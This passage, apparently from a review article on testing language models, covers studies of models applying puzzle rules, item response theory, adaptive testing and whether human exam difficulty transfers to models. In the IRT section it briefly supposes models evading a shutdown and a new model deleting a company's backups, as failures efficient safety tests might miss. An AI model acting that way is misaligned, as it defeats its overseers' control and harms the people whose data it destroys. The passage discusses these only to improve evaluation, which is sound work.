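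The change in the ranking is harder to dismiss. Kimi had the lowest score on the standard task but matched Claude on all five uses. It did at least as well on each of the other uses as on the standard task, so the standard task is not just an easier test of the same skill. A tester who chose between these models by their standard task scores would learn little about which could use the rules more flexibly.

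The results also varied between runs. GPT-5.4 passed all five uses on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in the other, but only 146 puzzles were in both groups. Computing effort also affected the scores, with Claude's falling from 37.6% to 21.8% in a single run without its thinking budget. The researchers mostly used low-effort settings, so these scores are not the best the models could have achieved.

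The test favoured the models in one respect, because its puzzles are public and developers have reportedly used them in training. On 50 new puzzles, the models scored 17% to 64% on the standard task and 1% to 8% on all five uses. The 8% is uncertain because there were so few puzzles, and its 95% interval runs from 4% to 15%. The team kept a new puzzle if at least one of the two or three colleagues who tried it could solve the standard task. This shows that the puzzles are solvable, but not that people would pass all five uses.

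### An agreement figure that is largely built in

Beger and colleagues also examined cases where a model had written a correct program, one that reproduced the puzzle's original examples and its test answer. They compared the program's output with the model's answers in three of the other tasks. The output matched 99.1% of the model's correct answers but only 21.1% of its incorrect ones. They present this as direct evidence that models contradict rules they have stated correctly.

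Most of that contrast follows from the design, because a correct program must disagree with a wrong answer on a yes-or-no judgement. The remaining agreement comes from programs that passed the original examples but give wrong answers on other grids.

A more useful measure is how often models gave a wrong answer after writing a correct program. The published counts imply that the five models together misjudged 7% of the pairs, failed in 16% of attempts to make up a new pair, and failed in 10% of attempts to work backwards. In these cases, the model failed to use a rule it had formulated itself, and had stated more strictly than a verbal definition would. Such failures are much less frequent than those of 2025, but the tasks are too different to show how much models have improved. A programmer who has written correct code may also slip when doing the same steps by hand, and the results don't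 show which errors are slips of this kind and which come from misunderstanding.

The models had particular trouble rejecting wrong answers that people had produced. On the 50 new puzzles, they accepted 47% to 71% of these answers, and usually a far smaller share of the errors that a program had introduced. So some mistakes that seem plausible to people are also hard for models to reject, although a model that accepts a mistake wouldn't necessarily make it.

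### Breadth against repetition

Passing all five uses once was weak evidence that GPT-5.4 would pass them again. Beger and colleagues took puzzles on which the model had passed everything, removed those with trivial rules, and kept 20. They tested each puzzle ten more times with new grids. The model failed at least once on 15 of the 20 puzzles and passed 70% of the new tests on average.

Some of this decline is to be expected, because the researchers had selected puzzles the model had just solved, sometimes by luck. But luck alone does not explain the pattern. If the model had a 70% chance of passing each test on every puzzle, it would pass all ten tests on about 3% of the puzzles, but it did so on 25%. It seems to have had a firm grasp of a few rules and a shaky grasp of the others. Two additional tests were enough to reveal failures on 11 of the 15 puzzles on which it failed.

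The researchers ran each program the model had written on up to 10,000 further grids, and none that had passed the original check later failed. A program carries out the same steps every time, while the model has to work out each answer from scratch. The experiment could not separate the effect of new grids from the model's own randomness.

A tester with a fixed budget has to choose between asking about several uses of a rule and asking about one use several times. On the same 20 puzzles, asking about five different uses revealed at least one failure in 25.5% of trials, while asking about a typical single use five times did so in 20.2%. The researchers conclude that testing different uses finds more failures than repeating one. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 1.0 to 10.5 percentage points, so the advantage could be small. According to a footnote, the difference nearly disappears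 without the task of making up a new pair, with figures of 15.0% and 14.4%.

Testing several uses of a concept catches more failures than repeating one use, partly for a statistical reason. Suppose a model fails one of the five uses half the time and never fails the others. Testing each use once detects the weakness in 50% of trials. Picking one use at random and testing it five times detects it in only about 19%, because there is a one-in-five chance of picking the weak use. More generally, if runs are independent, testing different uses will on average catch at least as many failures as repeating one, and strictly more whenever the uses differ in difficulty. This effect can occur even if a model's understanding in one task doesn't contradict its understanding in another. It would also explain why the gap almost disappears without the most erratic task.

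Testing a wide range of tasks still makes sense when the tester does not know where a model is weak. If the weak task is already known, the tester should repeat it. In the imaginary case, five repeats would reveal the weakness 97% of the time.

### Ten questions about the same rule

A single correct answer can mislead even when the task stays the same. For *ConceptARC at Scale* (November 2026), Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues generated 1,600 new ARC-type puzzles, 100 for each of 16 concepts such as "inside and outside" or "count". Each puzzle had three worked examples and ten test grids that followed the same rule. The study covered eight reasoning models with publicly available weights and none of the leading commercial models.

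The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.5% of the test grids. It got at least one grid right on 93.2% of the puzzles but all ten on only 23.2%. If a tester had given it one grid from each puzzle and treated a correct answer as proof that it knew the rule, it would have solved all ten grids in only about 37% of the puzzles it passed.

Most of the inconsistency seems to come from the models rather than from ambiguous puzzles, which could produce the same pattern. Mondorf and colleagues checked every puzzle by hand and corrected the 6.2% that were inconsistent or unclear. On about 69% of the puzzles, every test grid was solved by at least one model.

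Neural networks can be trained to apply a rule more consistently. VARC, a small model trained from scratch on the puzzles' worked examples, solved all ten grids on 2% of puzzles with three examples per puzzle and on 58.3% with 24. With 24 examples, it solved 77.4% of individual grids, so when it solved one grid, it solved all ten in that puzzle about three-quarters of the time. A short test was therefore much more informative about the model when it had seen more examples of the rule.

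Qwen3.5-27B solved 83% of the grids for "center" but 33% for "count" and 36% for "same/different", and other models also did poorly on counting and comparison. Qwen's internal activity tended to be similar for puzzles that required the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object. This suggests that the model represents the kind of change a puzzle requires, but the experiments did not show that it uses this information to answer.

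### What people would have to do

Both studies from 2026 found that newer models still fail to use some rules reliably, even after answering correctly or writing a correct program. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released stronger models, which may do better. The results are good reason to ask more than one question about a rule. However, potemkin understanding requires mistakes that no person would make, and the results do not show that the models' mistakes are of that kind.

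People also get ARC puzzles wrong. According to Mondorf and colleagues, an earlier project collected attempts from about 1,700 people. Beger and colleagues found at least one incorrect human answer in that collection for 374 of their 400 puzzles. But those people did only the standard task, so their answers cannot show whether someone who has worked out a rule can also classify, repair and invert.

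A matched study would give people and models the same concepts or puzzles, tasks and marking. It would first record who could state the rule correctly, then count how often they misapplied it. It would need to repeat some tasks later to separate slips from lasting misunderstandings. If people who had written a correct rule misjudged 7% of the pairs, as the five models did, the models' errors would be no evidence against using a human test. If people misjudged almost none, the same test would support a much weaker conclusion about a model than about a person. The researchers would also need to compare answers item by item, because two groups can have the same error rate but get different questions wrong.

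## How item response theory measures ability from few questions

To compare answers item by item, a researcher has to separate how hard each item is from how able the test-taker is. A score of 60% could come from a weak candidate who took an easy test or a strong candidate who took a hard one. Psychometricians developed item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models, for human exams. The models estimate ability and difficulty together from a table of who got which items right. They can give a usable estimate from a few dozen questions, without a prior list of the test-takers' misconceptions.

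In the one-parameter model, each test-taker has an ability θ and each item has a difficulty b, both on the same scale. The probability P of a right answer depends only on the gap between them:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

If ability equals difficulty, the test-taker has a 50% chance. One unit of extra ability raises this to 73%, and two units to 88%.

The two-parameter model adds a discrimination a for each item:

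P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Discrimination (a) determines how steeply the chance of success rises with ability near the item's difficulty. When a is 1.5, a test-taker one unit above the difficulty succeeds 82% of the time and one a unit below it 18% of the time. When a is 0.5, the figures are 62% and 38%, so the item does little to distinguish the two. Some studies also use a third parameter, a minimum chance of success that allows for lucky guesses.

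The ability scale has no natural zero or unit, so researchers usually set the average of the test-takers used to fit the model at 0 and their standard deviation at 1. A θ of 1 then means one standard deviation above that group's average. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, caution that ability here means performance on a particular benchmark under a particular procedure, not general intelligence. If a researcher counts every refusal of a harmful request as a right answer, θ measures a tendency to refuse rather than a skill.

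### What the model assumes about errors

The formula gives each test-taker a single θ. Under the formula, two test-takers with the same θ therefore have the same chance of answering any given item correctly, and their errors differ only by luck. But a child with a subtraction bug and a child who makes careless slips can get the same θ, although the first will fail every sum of a certain kind. Some versions of IRT allow several abilities, but the researcher then has to work out how many there are and which items depend on each.

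Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted two-parameter models to eight safety benchmarks, using answers from up to 192 language models. When they looked for common factors behind the eight abilities, one factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted badly, while three explained 77%. They named the three refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, though they concede that it is unclear from the data whether there are two factors or three. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless requests that merely looked harmful. A single "safety" score would therefore combine refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, even though models that do better on one tend to do worse on the other.

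Even one benchmark can measure several abilities at once. In Takayama and Shimizu's analysis of MMLU, a single component accounted for 64% of the variation in high school psychology but only 26% in abstract algebra.

IRT also assumes that once ability is known, the answer to one item doesn't help predict the answer to another. Patterned errors break this assumption. A child with Borrow-Across-Zero who fails 305 − 117 will almost certainly fail 402 − 156 too, while another child of equal overall ability may get both right. Keystone sets rely on errors clumping in this way, whereas basic IRT models assume that difficulty and ability account for all the regularity in the errors.

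Success must also rise with ability. Some items violate this because their answer key is wrong, or because they contain a trap that only capable test-takers notice and fall into. Researchers tend to discard such items. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (Balkır, Pernthaller et al., 2026) excludes items on which weaker models outscore stronger ones, and *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang et al., 2026) excludes items whose results correlate only weakly with the total score. This is sensible for ranking models by skill, but in a safety evaluation it could remove items that should be kept. If only the more capable models see how to evade a shutdown, and do so, weaker models will outscore them on that scenario and it will look like a bad item.

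Finally, an item's difficulty and discrimination must be the same for every test-taker. An item violates this assumption if it is harder for one group than for another of equal ability, which psychometricians call differential item functioning. It therefore matters whose answers the researcher used to estimate a and b.

### Where the saving comes from

An answer is most informative when the tester cannot predict it. If a test-taker has a 99% chance of getting a question right, their answer will almost always be the expected one and barely change the estimate of their ability.

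The size of this effect follows from the formula. As ability changes, P changes at the rate aP(1 − P), so a steep curve makes ability easier to read from the answers. The answers also vary by chance, with variance P(1 − P). Statisticians define an item's information about θ as the square of the slope divided by the variance:

I = a²P(1 − P)

If the answers are independent given ability, the tester can add up the information from all the items. The standard error of the ability estimate is then about one over the square root of that total.

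For an item with a discrimination of 1.5 and a difficulty equal to the test-taker's ability, P is 0.5 and the information is 0.5625. If the item is two units too easy, P is 0.95 and the information falls to about 0.10. The standard errors for tests made up of such items are:

| Number of items | Matched to ability | Two units too easy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.60 | 1.40 |
| 20 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 80 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

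Five items whose difficulty matches the test-taker's ability measure that ability more precisely than 20 easy ones. Halving the standard error takes four times as many items of the same kind, as in random sampling.

A standard error of 0.60 is still large on a scale where the standard deviation is 1. If abilities follow a normal distribution, five matched items place an average test-taker only between the 12th and 88th percentiles, with 95% confidence. Twenty items narrow the range to between the 28th and 72nd. Five questions can separate a very strong candidate from a very weak one, but they can't make much finer distinctions.

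The calculation also depends on the answers to different items being independent. Suppose the 20 items come in five groups of four, and a test-taker always gets a whole group right or a whole group wrong. The tester would report a standard error of 0.30, but the true figure is 0.60 because the test contains only five separate pieces of evidence.

### Choosing each question from the last answer

A tester can't match items to someone's ability before knowing it, so computerized adaptive testing chooses items during the test. The program starts with a guess, usually that the test-taker is average, and picks the item that is most informative at that level. After each answer, it updates the estimate and picks the most informative remaining item, until the standard error is small enough or the test reaches its maximum length.

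The table below shows an example with four questions. It assumes that every question has a discrimination of 1.5 and that abilities in the population follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The program starts from that distribution, so the standard error begins at 1.

| Question | Difficulty | Answer | New ability estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Right | 0.49 | 0.82 |
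| 2 | 0.5 | Wrong | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.1 | Right | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.4 | Wrong | 0.17 | 0.56 |

The steps get smaller as evidence accumulates. A stronger test-taker would have answered the second question correctly and been given a harder one next. Two people can therefore take entirely different tests and still receive estimates on the same scale.

A teacher sets 305 − 117 to catch particular bugs in a child's subtraction, whereas the adaptive program would select it only because it is about as hard as the child can manage. Any other problem with the same difficulty and discrimination would suit the program's purpose equally well.

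Researchers differ in how they choose questions and when they stop testing. Li and colleagues pick at random from the five most informative questions so that the test does not rely too heavily on one type. Balkır and colleagues want to rank several models, so they stop testing a model once its position relative to its neighbours is clear and use the remaining questions on closely matched models.

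### Adaptive tests of language models

In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) used the results of 102 language models to estimate the difficulty and discrimination of items in six benchmarks. They then tested six other models, each at 61 to 94 points during its training. To check the results, they measured how well a model's rank on one benchmark predicted its rank on another that targets the same capability.

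With ten random items and ordinary percentage scores, the predicted rank was off by 20.0 places on average. Scoring ten random items with IRT reduced this to 14.1, and choosing the items adaptively reduced it to 10.1. With 500 items the gap was small, at 9.1 places for ordinary scoring and 8.3 for the adaptive test. On MMLU, the adaptive test predicted ranks better than random sampling did with fifty times as many items.

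The number of items needed also varied as a model improved. When Hofmann and colleagues stopped each test once the ability estimate reached a set precision, one model needed about 20 items on the commonsense benchmark HellaSwag early in training and more than 80 midway through. Adaptive tests also contained fewer mislabelled questions, with an average of 0.01 compared with 0.75 in a random test of 100 MMLU items. Mislabelled items tend to be poor at separating stronger models from weaker ones, so adaptive tests rarely include them.

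Li and colleagues called their system ATLAS and worked with more than 3,000 models. On HellaSwag, the adaptive test used an average of 41 items to estimate the ability a model would show on the full set of 5,600, with an average error of 0.157. A random sample of 100 items had an error of 0.240. The difference was smaller after they converted the abilities back into percentage scores, with errors of 2.0 percentage points for the adaptive test and 2.4 for the random sample. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of factual accuracy, 48 adaptive items were slightly less accurate than 100 random ones by this measure, with errors of 2.3 and 2.1 points.

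Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, used adaptive testing to compare mixtures of training data. Developers often train small models on several mixtures to predict which one will produce the best larger model. The researchers had answers from 6,612 saved versions of small models to 37,682 questions in ten benchmarks. They estimated the item properties from models trained on five of the 25 mixtures, then tested models from the other 20 with 50 questions per benchmark.

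The paper describes this in one place as 50 questions out of 37,682, and claims a reduction of 99.9%. But the method used up to 50 questions on each of ten benchmarks, or up to 500 in total, a reduction of about 98.7%. On seven benchmarks, it picked between mixtures at least as well as the traditional approach. On the other three, including HellaSwag, it produced no useful trend. Truong and colleagues attribute this to the items, which were so alike in difficulty and discrimination that each added little information.

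Part of their success came from recording the probability that a model assigned to the correct option, not only whether it answered correctly. This probability carries much more information, and human candidates can't supply it. In simulations of the one-parameter item response model, they could estimate item difficulties well from two test-takers using these probabilities, but needed at least 64 using right-or-wrong answers. These probabilities are unavailable for many commercial models, and models that reason before answering may not have a simple equivalent.

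Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared adaptive and random item selection on eight safety benchmarks. On three of them, about ten adaptively chosen items estimated the full score with 18–34% less error than ten random items. Matching that accuracy would take about 15 to 23 random items, if the error of a random sample is inversely proportional to the square root of its size. At 50 items, random sampling matched or beat the adaptive test on five of the eight benchmarks.

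Random sampling can achieve most of a 97–99% reduction in questions compared with the full benchmark. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, compared 11 ways of predicting full scores from 50 questions, on 19 benchmarks. An IRT-based method had an average error of 3.5 percentage points on models similar to those it had been fitted to, against 4.8 for a random sample. With 100 questions, the random sample's error fell to 3.3 points. IRT therefore seems to save roughly half of the questions a random sample would need to estimate a benchmark score. Hofmann and colleagues found much larger gains in predicting ranks from very short tests.

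### Items calibrated on other models

All of these studies estimated difficulty and discrimination from the answers of other language models, a step called calibration. The objection that Mancoridis and colleagues raise against human exams therefore doesn't apply directly. The method works even if models and people find entirely different questions hard, provided that the new model resembles the models used for calibration.

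Zhang and colleagues tested the methods on models unlike those used for calibration. They calibrated each method on the weaker half of the available models and applied it to the top 30%. The IRT method's average error rose from 3.5 to 5.1 points, which was worse than the random sample's 4.6. Random sampling combined with regression, one of the best methods for similar models, had an error of 13.6 points. Errors tended to be larger when a new model's answers agreed less with those of the calibration models. *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (2025) improves predictions by selecting calibration models that agree with the new one, often from the same family.

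Li and colleagues found a milder decline. They calibrated school science questions on 2,998 models released before May 2024 and tested 322 later ones. The average error in ability rose from 0.084 to 0.126, and the error in percentage scores rose from 3.2 to 4.4 points. Holding out the whole Mixtral family had a similar effect on the error in percentage scores but hardly any on the error in ability. These results suggest that item properties stay reasonably stable between generations of openly available models. They are weaker evidence about leading models trained by new methods, which most need safety evaluations.

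Adaptive tests also have a ceiling for very capable models. Hofmann and colleagues point out that their method assigns the same maximum difficulty to every question that no calibration model answered correctly. An adaptive test quickly moves a stronger model to those questions, but it has no way to rank them by difficulty. They recommend updating the calibration regularly, which requires running new models on many more questions than the short test contains. Balkır and colleagues estimate that their calibration saves more work than it takes after about 70 model evaluations on a dataset.

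### Few test-takers, many of them related

Human exams often have thousands of candidates and perhaps a hundred questions, whereas language model benchmarks tend to have thousands of questions and far fewer models. Truong and colleagues note that even 100 test-takers is typically too few for IRT in human testing.

Small samples do the most harm to estimates of discrimination. When only a few models are tested, an item may by chance separate the stronger ones from the weaker ones perfectly. The fitting program then assigns it an enormous discrimination, because a steeper curve always fits those answers better. Adaptive tests select items with high discrimination, so they tend to select the ones whose discrimination researchers have overestimated.

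Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured this by splitting their models into two halves. They took the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half and estimated their discrimination again in the other. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, these items kept only 28% of their original discrimination on average. Because information depends on the square of discrimination, matched items would provide about 8% of the information the tester expected, and a reported standard error of 0.30 would really be about 1.1. When the researchers added statistical assumptions that pull extreme values towards ordinary ones, retention rose to 68%, but a reported standard error of 0.30 would still really be about 0.44.

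Asking the same model again better measures how that model responds but, as Takayama and Shimizu explain, adds no new test-taker. Balkır and colleagues ran 21 models at four temperature settings each and refer to 84 configurations, but the number of separate test-takers is much closer to 21 for judging how difficult an item is for models in general.

Different models may also be closely related. Developers often train on similar data, and many publicly listed models are modified versions of a few originals. In *Latency-Response Theory Model*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) fitted a version of IRT to the answers and reasoning lengths of more than 80 open models, using the standard assumption that the models' abilities are independent of one another. A hundred variants of one original could share its unusual errors, and the calibration would then treat those shared errors as a property of the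 questions.

Takayama and Shimizu's data show signs of such family differences. They combined results for 6,544 model entries and plotted each model's estimated ability in high school government and politics against the average probability it gave to the correct answers. The points formed several separate bands, one made up mostly of models derived from Mistral. Models from different families could therefore reach the same ability estimate in different ways.

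### What an ability estimate leaves out

In the one-parameter model, if everyone answers the same items, θ depends only on how many they get right, not on which ones. The two-parameter model gives more weight to items with high discrimination. *Position* (2025), a paper on what AI evaluations measure, points out that two AI models with equal accuracy can therefore receive different ability estimates. Li and colleagues give an example from the commonsense benchmark WinoGrande, where two AI models scored 83.3% but had estimated abilities of 1.2 and 0.6. The one with the higher estimate did better on the harder items, which also discriminated more.

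Some evidence favors θ over accuracy as a summary of performance. When Li and colleagues split benchmarks in half at random, ability estimates from the two halves ranked the models more consistently than accuracy did. The rank correlation between results on a set of grade-school word problems and on MMLU's elementary mathematics questions was also higher for ability estimates (0.74) than for accuracy (0.50).

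But a good summary of a model's skill can be a very poor guide to its result on any single item. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared 8,911 pairs of models and found 41 pairs that a 40-item ability test could not separate on any of the safety benchmarks. Half of these pairs disagreed on at least 1,052 of the 5,067 items, or about a fifth, and no pair in the whole group disagreed on fewer than 284. These disagreements are not evidence that the IRT model has failed, because two AI models that each have an 88% probability of passing every item would disagree on 21% of the items by chance alone.

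That 88% can mean two different things, and the difference matters for a safety evaluation. If a model's answer varies from run to run, the figure may mean that the model passes the item in 88% of runs. If the model always answers the same way, it means that 88% of models with that ability pass, and the ability estimate cannot show whether this particular model always passes or always fails. Person-fit statistics can flag a model whose overall pattern of answers is improbable for its ability, but a single unexpected failure among hundreds of answers will rarely stand out.

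Selecting informative items makes this worse. When nearly every model passes an item, P(1 − P) is close to zero, so an adaptive test will rarely include it. Li and colleagues discard items that more than 95% of models answer correctly, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues remove those on which all models got the same result. Such items don't help rank the models already tested. But a new model might delete a company's backups when every earlier model left them alone. That failure would be the evaluation's most important result, and an efficient test would probably have left out the item that reveals it.

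## Whether question difficulty carries over from people to models

The adaptive tests described so far relied on difficulties estimated from other models' answers. But many questions given to models come from human exams, whose publishers estimated the difficulties from human candidates' answers. If those difficulties also held for models, a tester could place a model on the human scale after a few dozen questions and predict how it would do on the rest. The tester could also skip the easy questions once the model had passed the hard ones, as adaptive tests for people do.

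### Measurement invariance and differential item functioning

A test has measurement invariance if test-takers of equal ability have the same chances of giving each answer, whatever group they belong to. For answers X, ability θ and group g, this means:

P(X | θ, g) = P(X | θ)

People and models can differ in ability without violating this condition.

An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) when people and models with the same ability have different chances of passing it. Suppose that 70% of people with an ability of 0 pass a question about a chest X-ray, but only 40% of models with that ability do. A tester who scores models using the human difficulty will underestimate their ability.

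To look for DIF, a researcher has to put people and models on one scale. The usual method is to choose "anchor" questions that seem equally hard for both groups, match test-takers on those, and compare the groups on the remaining questions. This method can't detect a difference in difficulty that is the same for every question. If every question, including the anchors, is one unit harder for models than for people, the models will look one unit less able and no question will show DIF.

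Differential item functioning (DIF) analysis compares groups, so it can reveal errors that many models share but may miss errors specific to individual models. If one model fails a question about kidneys and another fails one about lungs, the models' average score on each question could still match the human average.

### Person fit

Person fit can detect a single test-taker whose right and wrong answers form an improbable pattern. Take two questions with a discrimination of 1.5, an easy one with a difficulty of −2 and a hard one with a difficulty of +2. A test-taker with an ability of 0 has a 95.3% chance of passing the easy question and a 4.7% chance of passing the hard one. The four possible results have these probabilities:

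| Easy question | Hard question | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 0.907 |
| Wrong | Right | 0.002 |
| Right | Right | 0.045 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.045 |

Passing only the easy question and passing only the hard one both give a score of one out of two and, because the discriminations are equal, the same ability estimate, 0. Yet the first result is about 400 times as likely as the second at every level of ability. Someone who saw only the score or the ability estimate would not know that the second result was very unusual.

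On a longer test, a common person-fit statistic measures how many standard deviations the likelihood of the whole response pattern is from what the IRT model expects at the test-taker's ability. Researchers often flag values below −1.96. Suppose a test has 20 questions like the easy one and 20 like the hard one, and a test-taker gets 20 right. If they fail two easy questions and pass two hard ones, the statistic is about −1.6, which is above the cutoff, so a single failure on an easy question would also go unnoticed. If they fail three easy questions and pass three hard ones, the statistic is about −3.1, which is below the cutoff.

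### Models answering questions written for people

In *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025) compared 18 openly available models with people on 1,053 multiple-choice questions. The questions came from American school tests in reading, history and economics, and from Cambridge reading tests for learners of English. The researchers recorded the probability each model gave each option, averaged over four orderings of the options. They then checked whether models gave the right answer a higher probability on questions that more people had answered correctly.

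Human difficulty and model confidence matched best on reading questions for intermediate learners, where the correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.56 across the models. If both measures roughly follow a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.56 means that when people find one of two questions easier, the model is more confident on that question about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most of the other correlations were weaker. On some history questions for fourth-graders, several models were significantly more confident on questions that were harder for an average pupil. Human answers correlated almost perfectly with the difficulties in this check, so noisy questions don't explain the result.

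The models resembled one another much more than they resembled people, even across families. The larger ones put nearly all their probability on one option, usually the correct one, and their answers revealed little about which wrong answers tempt people. This weakens the case for reusing human exams as keystone sets, since wrong options that detect people's misunderstandings may not detect a model's.

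Säuberli and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound because they adjusted each model's confidence to fit the human answers and then measured the fit on the same answers. But the models were at a disadvantage on questions with pictures, which were more common in history and economics, because they had to work from written descriptions. One model's confidence is also an imperfect stand-in for the share of a group that would pass.

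Difficulty seems to carry over better in some subjects. In *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe an earlier experiment in which GPT-3.5 put questions in nearly the same order of difficulty as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.87. But the difficulty values had a typical error of 1.90 on a scale where the questions ran from −2 to 2. In the one-parameter model, an error of that size can lead to a predicted 87% chance of success when the actual chance is 50%.

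Earlier studies had already found that models can get easy questions wrong. Brant, Kühn and Pang (2026), in *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs*, cite work that found larger models still unreliable in some areas of low difficulty.

### Models predicting how people will do

Correlations are much higher in studies where models imitate students. In *Take Out Your Calculators*, Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) had models play students of varying ability and fitted an IRT model to the simulated answers. The resulting difficulty estimates correlated with the real difficulties at up to 0.75 in grade 4, 0.76 in grade 8 and 0.82 in grade 12. Some of the models that predicted difficulty well were relatively weak at mathematics.

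Zhou and colleagues used 15 fraction-subtraction problems that 536 middle-school pupils had answered. When they asked Gemini 3.1 Pro 536 times to predict a typical pupil's answers, it produced only five different patterns of right and wrong answers, compared with 267 from the real pupils, and 64% of its answer sheets were perfect. The researchers then told the model which of five skills, such as borrowing from a whole number, each imaginary pupil had mastered, and the number of patterns rose to 133.

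These skill profiles also improved most models' estimates of difficulty. For Gemini 3.0 Flash with thinking mode on, the rank correlation between estimated and real difficulty rose from 0.24 to 0.86, and to 0.90 when the mix of profiles matched the real pupils. For Qwen 3.5 27B, one of the weaker models, the correlation fell from 0.54 to 0.42 with the unmatched profiles. The problems are public and much studied, so the models may have seen them in training.

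These results are useful to exam publishers, who could try out new questions without recruiting pupils, but they provide little evidence about whether models make human errors. A model that writes 212 for 305 − 117 because it is playing a child with a subtraction bug does not have the bug itself. Zhou and colleagues similarly caution that matching human statistics does not imply that a model solves the problems as people do.

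Models can also judge difficulty without answering the questions. Brant and colleagues asked ten models to rate 1,031 questions from Brazil's national high school exam on a scale from 1 to 10, and compared the ratings with official difficulties based on students' answers. The best models ranked the questions moderately well, but the models systematically rated them as easier than they were. They did much worse on questions with pictures, which they received as text.

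*LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (Xiong, Walker and Jiang, 2026) compared judging questions with answering them as ways for models to predict how hard the questions are for people. It used questions from American licensing exams for doctors and physician assistants. Six open models judged how hard the questions were, and 13 open models answered them. The best combination of judgements, answers and basic features of the questions reached rank correlations with human difficulty of 0.447 on the doctors' exam and 0.494 on the physician assistants' exam. Most of the useful information came from asking models which of two questions was harder. Adding the models' answers brought only small gains, which could be due to chance.

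A model may have a fair idea of which questions people find hard, while its own successes and failures add little to that idea. A tester who asks a model which safety questions are hard and drops the ones it rates easy is relying on the model's knowledge of people, which may be a poor guide to the model's own mistakes.

### Odd patterns and overly tidy ones

Person-fit statistics have revealed unusual patterns in models' answers to medical questions. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Competency, Not Performance*, gave 71 models 1,100 questions on 11 topics and kept the 645 that seemed to measure one ability per topic. They estimated difficulty from the models' answers, so their statistics compare each model with other models, not with people.

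An early Mistral model's results fit the theory. It passed 73.1% of the easiest questions, and its success rate fell steadily to 2.6% on the hardest. But a version of CodeLlama did better on medium questions than on easy ones, passing 13.7% and 9.6% respectively. Some strong models also did better on harder questions. OpenAI's codex-mini passed 88.5% of the easiest questions and 98.1% of the next easiest group.

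Weak models had anomalous answer patterns more often than strong ones. When a weak model correctly answered three or more questions in one topic that were each answered correctly by fewer than a fifth of all models, its person-fit value was usually below −1.96. Someone looking only at accuracy would take those answers as signs of knowledge. Luo and colleagues attribute them to sensitivity to question format, but do not settle what happened in any particular model.

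Guessing could produce the same result, because the two-parameter model does not account for it. With a discrimination of 1.5, the model gives a test-taker with an ability of −2 about a 0.25% chance of answering a question with a difficulty of +2 correctly. Someone who guesses among four options has a 25% chance, a hundred times higher, so even a few lucky guesses will look very unlikely under the model. Some failures on easy questions may also come from the scoring, which counted an answer as wrong if the program could not extract a clear letter from it. A person-fit flag is a good reason to read a model's answers, but it doesn't show why the pattern is unusual.

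A language model's answers can also fit a human scale badly because they are too regular. *Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (Song and Hong, 2026) used 14 questions on which 6,245 Korean adults had rated their own digital skills. The researchers asked an open model to answer as 1,300 imaginary people with matching demographics. When question difficulties were fixed at the values estimated from the human answers, the language model's answers were more regular than the IRT model predicts on 12 of the 14 questions.

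People chose the lowest rating in 13.7% of answers about mobile devices and 21.5% of answers about computers. The model, answering as invented people, chose it in at most 0.3%. Among people aged 60 or over with no more than a primary education, 86.3% gave themselves the lowest rating on every computer question, but none of the invented people did. Because the model was not rating itself, its answers are no evidence about its own abilities. They do show a weakness in internal consistency as a standard check. The model's answers scored about 0.94 out of 1, which would normally reassure a test developer, even though a large part of the human range was missing.

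### The same models in another language

Difficulty can shift even when the test-takers stay the same. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) gave about 100 open models translated questions from two benchmarks, with 250 grade-school word problems in 11 languages and 400 MMLU questions in seven. They used the quarter of the questions whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages as anchors. They then tested whether each remaining question was harder or easier than in English, after allowing for the overall difference between the two languages.

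On average, 48.3% of the word problems and 31.8% of the MMLU questions showed significant DIF. In Swahili, 69% of the MMLU questions did. Across both benchmarks, the chance of a correct answer typically shifted by about 22 percentage points, and by about 38 points on questions with significant DIF.

These figures are probably somewhat too high. Many open models are closely related, so 100 of them provide less independent evidence than the significance tests assume. Estimation error also inflates the average absolute shift, because errors in opposite directions don't cancel. A poor translation may also change the question itself. Still, the shifts are large given that the same models answered in each language, and people differ from models in many more ways than a model answering in English differs from itself answering in Swahili.

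The models kept largely the same ranking. Dhar and colleagues used question difficulties in one language to pick the most informative half of the benchmark, then compared the models' ranking on that half with their ranking on the full benchmark in another language. For models not used in the calibration, the rank correlation was 0.949 on the word problems and 0.877 on MMLU. When some questions become harder and others easier, much of the effect cancels out in the total score. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, and larger ones may be less sensitive to translation.

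### The case for tests made for AI

*Position* argues that researchers should stop giving models human tests and develop tests specifically for AI. It compares the current practice to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but a reading of zero would not mean that the robot had died.

The paper gives two main reasons. First, the properties of the questions were estimated on people and may not hold for models (the problem of invariance). Second, the trait itself may take a different form in models, or not exist in them at all. In that case, recalibrating the questions would measure something undefined more precisely. The paper's example is a personality questionnaire, where the argument is easier to accept than for arithmetic.

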